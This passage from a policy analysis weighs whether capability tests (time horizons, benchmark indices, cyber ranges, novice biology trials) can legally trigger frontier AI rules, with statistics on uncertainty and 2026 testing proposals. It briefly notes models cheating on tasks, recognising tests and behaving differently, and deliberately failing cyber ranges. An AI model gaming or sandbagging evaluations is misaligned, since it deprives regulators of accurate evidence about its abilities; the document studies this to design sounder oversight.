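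Astra's score also varied with reasoning effort. On the standard harness it fell to 17.5% at low effort but rose to 35.2% with no reasoning, while on the other harness it never dropped below 96.7%. The same model could therefore score from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same games without cheating. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness.

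ARC Prize publishes both results because they measure different things. The standard harness allows fairer comparisons between companies, and the other shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A law about danger should use the second result, since customers and attackers will use those tools. However, that harness preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so an outside checker would have to trust part of the process. A run cost between $17,000 and $50,000, which is small compared with the cost of training but not trivial if a regulator wanted several runs of each of 300 models.

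Officials could infer little about harm from a high score on ARC-AGI-3, whichever harness a law specified. ARC Prize describes the benchmark as narrow, with fixed rules and goals that do not reflect the open-endedness of the real world. Like the general index, it might help officials choose models to examine more closely, but it couldn't justify an order to withhold one.

### Cyber ranges

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built one called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. This task is much closer to the harm that legislators worry about than a puzzle game or a programming exercise, and at the end the model either controls the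 network or does not.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower", a second range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None reported |

The earlier Mythos version was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps across ten attempts. The later version was a newer *checkpoint*, a saved state of the same model after more training. AISI says newer checkpoints can change its estimates of the frontier without any new model release. If a law covered models that succeed in at least half of their attempts, it would not have covered Mythos Preview on the first test but would have on the second, although the product name was the same. Lawmakers would have to specify which version to test and when to test again.

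Ten attempts is also a small sample, so the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, each would have about a 27% chance of three or fewer successes and about a 26% chance of six or more. The later version's three successes on "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, are better evidence that it had improved.

For an attacker who can keep trying, a success rate of 30% is as good as 60%, which is a reason for a rule to count any complete takeover. The rule would have to set how many attempts testers allow and how much computing each attempt can use. AISI's charts plot progress against the amount of text a model processes, up to 100 million tokens.

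A range also leaves out much of what makes real attacks hard. AISI cautioned that its results apply to weakly defended systems and that performance against hardened ones remains uncertain, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. In a well-run company, security staff and software look for intruders, and a failed attempt may alert them. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* also treats the three successes in ten as incomplete evidence.

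How much this matters depends on the wording of the law. Many real networks are poorly defended, so a model that takes over a range without help endangers their owners, and a court could reasonably accept the result as proof of that. It would not show that the model had reached a level like OpenAI's "Critical", which concerns well-defended critical systems.

Ranges can also become too easy. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's test environment and broken so sharply with earlier trends that forecasting had become unreliable. AISI can build harder ranges that include defenders, but each new range starts with no results from earlier models for comparison.

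### Trials with novices in biology

Biological weapons have no range that a model can attack by itself, so testers have to measure uplift, the help a model gives to people. In a randomised trial in 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet.

Hardly anyone completed the whole series. About four people did in the group with AI (5.2%) and about five in the group without (6.6%), with about 77 people in each group. However, a statistical model that pooled the individual tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

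That interval runs from AI noticeably reducing the novices' chances of success to AI more than doubling them. Suppose a law required safeguards for any model that makes success at least 1.5 times as likely. The best estimate, 1.4, falls just short, but the trial results are nearly as compatible with a doubling as with no effect. Neither a regulator nor the developers could use the trial to prove whether the models met the threshold.

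More participants would help, but they would all need laboratory space, materials and weeks of supervision. If 5% of people complete the series without AI, a trial needs about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles the rate. A trial of single tasks could be smaller, because more people succeed at each one, but it would not measure whether a novice can complete all the steps.

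Even a large trial would settle the question only for the models it tested. Since the summer of 2025 the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen from 150 to 166 or 167, and no published laboratory trial has tested novices with a model from 2026. A court could learn from the 2025 trial how to run a good experiment, but not what a 2027 model does. The result also can't simply be scaled up for newer models. The novices mostly failed, possibly because they lacked practical skills that written advice conveys badly, and a better model might help with those a great deal or hardly at all.

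Uplift depends on what people have without the model, and a longer trial would not settle what the comparison group should have. When capable open-weight models are free to download, a control group with "only the internet" can use them too, so a new model will show less uplift over that group than over a group with no AI. A law that used uplift as its measure would therefore need a comparison like the one in SB 1047, against having no covered model at all.

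### Which measures could carry which duties

Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, so a low score on any of these measures is weaker evidence than a high one. For the fine in Bramling's case, a complete takeover of a cyber range would be the best evidence available, because the regulator could show the court what the model did and another team could try to repeat it. A time horizon or an index score would be enough for the less serious decision of whose models to examine more closely, provided the threshold were well inside the range that the tests measure reliably and officials treated results near it as undecided. A time horizon of four hours could serve as that threshold, but 16 hours could not. A novice trial is the most convincing measure in principle but the least usable, because the developer might replace the model before the result came in.

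| Property | Time horizons | General benchmarks and indices | Cyber ranges | Novice trials in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Moderate for software, poor elsewhere | Weak for any particular danger | Good for weakly defended networks | Strong for the models tested |
| Reliability | Poor near the top of the scale | Depends on the harness; many tests contain errors | Modest with ten attempts | Poor with 153 people |
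| Fixed elicitation standard | No agreed rule on cheating | No agreed harness or effort level | Needs a set number and size of attempts | Needs set training, time and tools |
| Resistance to gaming | Partial | Weak where models have seen the questions | Fairly strong, except for deliberate failure | Fairly strong |
| Availability | One to two weeks or more after access | Soon after training | After training | Months after training |
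| Checkability | Limited by company confidentiality | Good for public models | Good for a government tester | Slow and costly to repeat |
| Affordable cost | Moderate | Low for most tests | Moderate | High |
| Publishable rule | Yes, with secret tasks | Yes, with secret questions | Yes, with a secret network | Yes |
| Scale that does not run out | Unreliable above 16 hours; extended in November 2026 | Index yes, single tests no | Leading models finished both ranges | Yes for the ratio, though the comparison group changes |
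| Cut-off tied to harm | No | No | Partly | Possible, but nobody has set one |
| Owner able to update it | METR, with no legal role | Private organisations | AISI, with no power over a legal line | None |

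## What advances in measurement and legal design would allow capability triggers

It would be easier to fine Bramling based on a test score if evaluators made the scores more reliable or the legislature wrote a law that works even when scores are uncertain. Government institutes have made some progress, mostly on the easier kinds of testing. Several proposals from 2026 show what a law built around today's tests might look like.

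### Secured tests and written rules for running them

A test with legal consequences needs questions that no developer has used in training. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, in which developers volunteer their models and NIST runs them in a closed environment on data the models have never seen. In a road map, NIST (2026) promises common data, metrics and scoring. The programme has the secure setting that a capability trigger needs, but its first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet test for dangerous abilities.

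Written rules on elicitation are further along. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells them to divide a test's questions into three separate sets: two to five for exploring the model's behaviour, 70–80% for improving prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for calculating the final score. Without this split, the score may reflect how well evaluators tuned their prompts to particular questions instead of how capable the model is.

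This precaution means a legal test needs more tasks. On the earlier figures, separating a model with a 52% success rate from a 50% cut-off takes about 1,700 tasks. If those tasks are only a quarter of the total, evaluators need 6,800. But NAAIMES treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a few hundred tuning tasks would probably be enough for a test this large, so the total might be nearer 2,000.

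The guidance mostly tells evaluators to record choices such as reasoning effort, number of attempts and whether the developer's safeguards were on. It leaves the choices to them because the right ones depend on the purpose of the test. Two careful evaluators could therefore follow the guidance and report different scores for Bramling's model, so a regulator would have to set the values itself. The guidance also excludes uplift studies and tests of AI agents, which are closest to the harms that frontier laws address. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will pay particular attention to agents next. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a similar draft until March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

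### Testing one model in several laboratories

The same network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran its first joint test in November 2024. Members tested one model on two software platforms and examined how differences in method affected the results. They ran a second exercise in February 2025 and a third, on AI agents, later that year. AISI lists nine participants in the third, not including the United States.

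These exercises aimed to improve methods. A court would also want to know how much competent laboratories disagree about the same model. Having several laboratories test a model can reduce the uncertainty in its score more than adding questions to one laboratory's test. Suppose chance gives one laboratory's score a standard deviation of 3 points, and differences in method between laboratories contribute 4. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. Using four times as many questions would halve the part due to chance, but the total would fall only to about 4.3. If three laboratories each tested the model on their own questions and averaged the results, it would fall to about 2.9.

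Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST publication, use statistical models to separate the sources of variation in benchmark results and estimate how difficult each question is. Evaluators could extend these models to cover differences between laboratories, but they would need data from many more joint tests.

### Who may run the tests

A court also has to trust the people who ran the test. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and the UK's AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The paper proposes an accreditation programme with several grades of certificate, and a supervisory body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. In December 2025 eight evaluation groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared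 standards.

Accreditation would show that evaluators were competent, but not that the company had given them the right model. Bramling could hand over an earlier, weaker version. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. Only auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, and the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible. This gap matters little when companies cooperate, but a compulsory test must also work when they do not.

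A government could also run the tests itself. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework under which certified private assessors would do some of the work. Khan (2026) responds to this proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, arguing that governments usually certify private assessors when there are too many assessments for them to handle, and that there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers would not be paid by the companies they assess, and they could work more closely with classified information. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private testing may make sense as the number of models grows. Her argument is persuasive for the first years of a scheme, provided the agency can hire the testers.

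### Human times and trials with novices

Reliable time horizons require people to do the long tasks, but METR's newest suite relies mostly on estimates of how long those tasks would take people. Suppose evaluators want three successful human attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours. That is 3,600 hours of work, or 7,200 if half the attempts fail after taking just as long. At an assumed $150 an hour, 7,200 hours would cost about $1.1 million. This is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and evaluators could reuse the human times for every later model as long as the tasks stayed secret. Finding enough specialists who can spare a week is a harder problem than the cost.

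Uplift studies are much further from legal use. NAAIMES leaves them out and refers evaluators to guidance from RAND, a research organisation. A trial needs about 430 novices in each group to detect a doubling of a 5% success rate, so testing four models separately would take 3,440 people. Testing them against one shared control group would take 2,150, but it would not save much time because each novice still needs weeks in a laboratory.

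A quicker test could replace the trial if it reliably predicted the trial's result. Drug regulators accept lower blood pressure as evidence that some medicines work because long studies have linked it to fewer strokes. Evaluators would need to run both a short virology test and a full novice trial on many models before they could establish a similar link. They have one published trial, on models from mid-2025, so a reliable quick test is the least advanced of the improvements a capability trigger needs.

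### Who bears the doubt

A legislature does not have to wait for precise measurements if it decides in advance whether uncertainty should count for or against the developer. Suppose a law covers models with a 50% time horizon of more than 12 hours. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The law would cover the model if it used the estimate or the upper bound, but not if it used the lower bound.

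| Model | Estimate and interval | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound | Rough chance of a horizon above 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | Not covered | Covered | Covered | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | 46% |

The percentages assume that the uncertainty on each side of the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They also treat METR's "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16.

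If the statute uses the lower bound, uncertainty counts against the regulator, and the law applies only to models that have almost certainly passed the line. If it uses the upper bound, uncertainty counts against the developer, who has to comply until better evidence shows that its model is below the line. With an interval of the same relative width as Mythos's, a lower-bound rule would first cover models with an estimated horizon of about 22.6 hours, and an upper-bound rule would first cover them at about 3.5 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that difference amounts to nearly ten months of progress.

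If a statute specifies no bound, a court will apply its ordinary standard of proof, which in a civil case usually requires the regulator to show that something is more likely than not. Mythos would meet that standard at 80%, and Sol would narrowly fail it.

The choice of bound also affects who wants better tests. Under a lower-bound rule, Bramling gains from an imprecise result and has reason to give testers little time or access. Under an upper-bound rule, Bramling would pay for more tasks and more attempts if it believed its model was below the line. The regulator might then lose interest in precision, since imprecise tests would bring nearly every model under the law. A statute could limit these incentives by refusing to count an interval wider than a stated size until someone has repeated the test.

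Whether a trigger should use the upper or lower bound depends on the duty. With the invented costs used earlier, requiring a report was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above about 1%, requiring safeguards above about 3%, and withholding a model above about 23%. An upper-bound rule applies when there is at least about a 2.5% chance that the model has passed the threshold, so it suits reports and safeguards. A lower-bound rule requires about a 97.5% chance, which costs alone justify only if the burden is 39 times the loss that the duty would prevent. That is far too strict for most safety duties, though it may suit a large fine for ignoring the law.

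Whether to withhold a model depends largely on what share of models above the 12-hour line would cause the disaster. If all of them would, Mythos's 80% chance of being above the line would easily justify withholding it. If only one in ten would, the chance of danger would be 8%, and safeguards would be enough. The interval describes uncertainty about the score, so a legislature still needs separate evidence that the score indicates harm.

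The interval also does not account for the choice of scoring rule, which moved Sol's estimate from 11.3 hours to more than 270. The statute, or the regulation under it, has to specify how to treat cheating and how to calculate the interval before its choice of bound can determine whether a model meets the trigger.

### Compute first, then a compulsory test

A law could use compute to select models and then require a test before release. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that comes close to this design. The bill grew out of a framework that covers developers of very large models if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The framework could therefore cover a laboratory with no products, while the FRONTIER Act treats such a laboratory as a smaller developer.

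The draft bill is one of three 2026 proposals that would make testing compulsory. OpenAI's proposal would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give that job to the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The act would cover cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats, and the Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models.

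| Proposal | Who tests | Power to stop a release | If the government is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | CAISI | None | The developer may release the model |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, with regular reviews by registered outside evaluators | The Commerce Department can ask a federal judge to halt the model | Outside evaluators do the reviews |

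Khan mainly criticizes OpenAI's framework for relying on measurements that don't exist yet. Evaluators have no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, two of the four dangers the framework covers, and no agreed methods for cyber or biological abilities either. Under the framework, CAISI would develop the methods later, together with the companies it will test. Yet the framework would override state laws already in force, such as SB 53. If Congress overrode those laws before the methods were ready, the United States could go years without either the old rules or a working replacement. As a precedent for the delay, Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

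Her criticism leaves room for compulsory tests but affects the order in which they should be introduced, because a law that imposed them all at once would be weakest on the dangers that evaluators understand least. Congress could delay the override of state laws until the agency has published a working test, and it could begin with cyberattacks, where testers can check results quickly.

The deadline is a further weakness. The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. That is enough time for a cyber range but far too little for a trial with novices, so biology reviews would have to use quicker and weaker tests. If 30 models needed review in a year and each took one team 30 days, the agency would need three teams, and updated models would add to the work. Khan points out that automatic release weakens the requirement most when the agency is busiest. She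 suggests a limited extension instead, though companies would then have to wait when the government is slow.

Compute also determines which models are tested, so Wren, the small but strong model, would still escape. *Beyond Training* reports four ways to build a capable model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding an existing model, and using more compute to generate answers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that thresholds based jointly on compute and test results may improve on either alone. If a model has to exceed both thresholds, the law spares Heron but misses Wren. If exceeding either is enough, the law covers both, but someone has to test every model.

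Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, discuss a worldwide limit on training runs and would use capability tests to adjust its compute threshold. They think the tests are unsuitable as the main trigger because testers cannot look for dangers they have not thought of. But when a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than any previous model, regulators could lower the threshold, with a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Wren matches a 10^26 model with 2 × 10^25 operations, so its release might move the threshold to 10^25 if the margin were a factor of two. The new threshold would cover later models like Wren, but not Wren itself.

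### Definitions relative to the best models

Comparing models with each other is easier than measuring how dangerous they are. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a similar one-year rule that covers whole systems as well as models.

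On Epoch AI's index, the forum's rule would have set the bar for a frontier model at about 150 in September 2026. That was the score of GPT-5, released 13 months earlier. The leading model scored 166. Nobody would have to decide how dangerous a score of 150 is, and the bar would rise without a legislative vote.

The two rules give different results when companies hold back their best models. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so it was not widely deployed and the forum's 12 months could not start. If leading developers kept doing this, the bar would stay low and more models would count as frontier. The rule in *Frontier AI Auditing* does not depend on wide deployment, but outsiders may not know how good an unreleased model is.

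*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that a slowdown in progress would leave very few systems in scope. If the best score rose by only two points in a year, a model would have to be within two points of the leader to be covered. This is a problem because slower progress does not make existing models safer.

More seriously, the category drops models as their abilities become common. OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity in September 2026. If Astra counts as widely deployed from that month, a new model that equalled it in October 2027 would not be a frontier model under the forum's rule, even if anyone could download it and remove its safeguards. The rule suits an industry body choosing its members, but a law meant to prevent cyberattacks would also need a fixed test of cyber ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the possibility of combining one threshold for general ability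 with others for particular risks.

A regulator could give developers better notice by announcing each January the score that will trigger obligations for training runs starting that year. A developer would then know the threshold before it started training, though it would still have to guess how well its model would score.

### A definition that an agency maintains

The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct CAISI to write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks, in consultation with companies, and to update it regularly. A fixed definition in a statute goes out of date, and CAISI already tests models. In California's weaker version, a state department only recommends changes. An updated definition might address models like DeepSeek's, which fall below California's compute threshold even though CAISI found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than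 similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

CAISI's condition is the best argument against giving it this power now. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre, renamed CAISSI in 2026, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired and dismissed a director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act draft implies about $100 million a year, which would solve only some of these problems.

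Khan also warns that whoever writes the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. If companies supply the measurements and help design the tests, a neutral statute can enforce their preferences. She would have the agency publish its methods, get independent scientists to check them and decide the final wording itself. Since the definition would bind companies, the agency would also have to consult the public and give reasons for each change. That protects Bramling from sudden changes, but it slows the updates that delegation is meant to allow.

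Congress would need a fallback in case the agency produced nothing. The Biden order's placeholder of 10^26 operations was such a fallback, and the Commerce Department never replaced it. A fallback prevents a gap in the law, but it also lets an agency leave the hard question unanswered. An expiration date would push the agency to finish, but it could leave no rule at all if the agency missed it.

### A public screen in front of a secret test

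A law could make public the condition that requires a company to submit its model for testing, but keep the test itself secret. The condition might be a compute total or a score on a public benchmark. Bramling could then tell whether it had to submit a model without learning anything that would help it or an attacker get around the test. According to UK AISI, the Canadian AI safety institute recommends a similar division, in which evaluators explain what they tested and how, but withhold sensitive material such as biological and cyber datasets.

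Executive Order 14409 keeps far more secret than this, and lets the NSA set the standard and apply it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centres' contracts restrict work for others, so they don't depend on money from developers. They also already have secure facilities. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It accepts that another assessor would add time and cost.

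Such an assessor could catch a faulty question or a badly chosen cut-off. It would be less useful against political pressure, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint it. Bramling would still be unable to show a court why the result was wrong. A right to a second test by a different assessor, with new secret questions, would help more than a right to see the old questions.

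If a company can repeat a test and count only its lowest score, it may avoid the trigger by chance. In the earlier example, a model with a 52% success rate had about an 84% chance of scoring below the 50% cut-off at least once in five separate tests of 100 tasks. If the law required all 500 results to be combined, that chance would fall to about 17%. Results can be combined only if they come from the same model, so the law would also have to define how much a developer can change a model before it counts as a new one.
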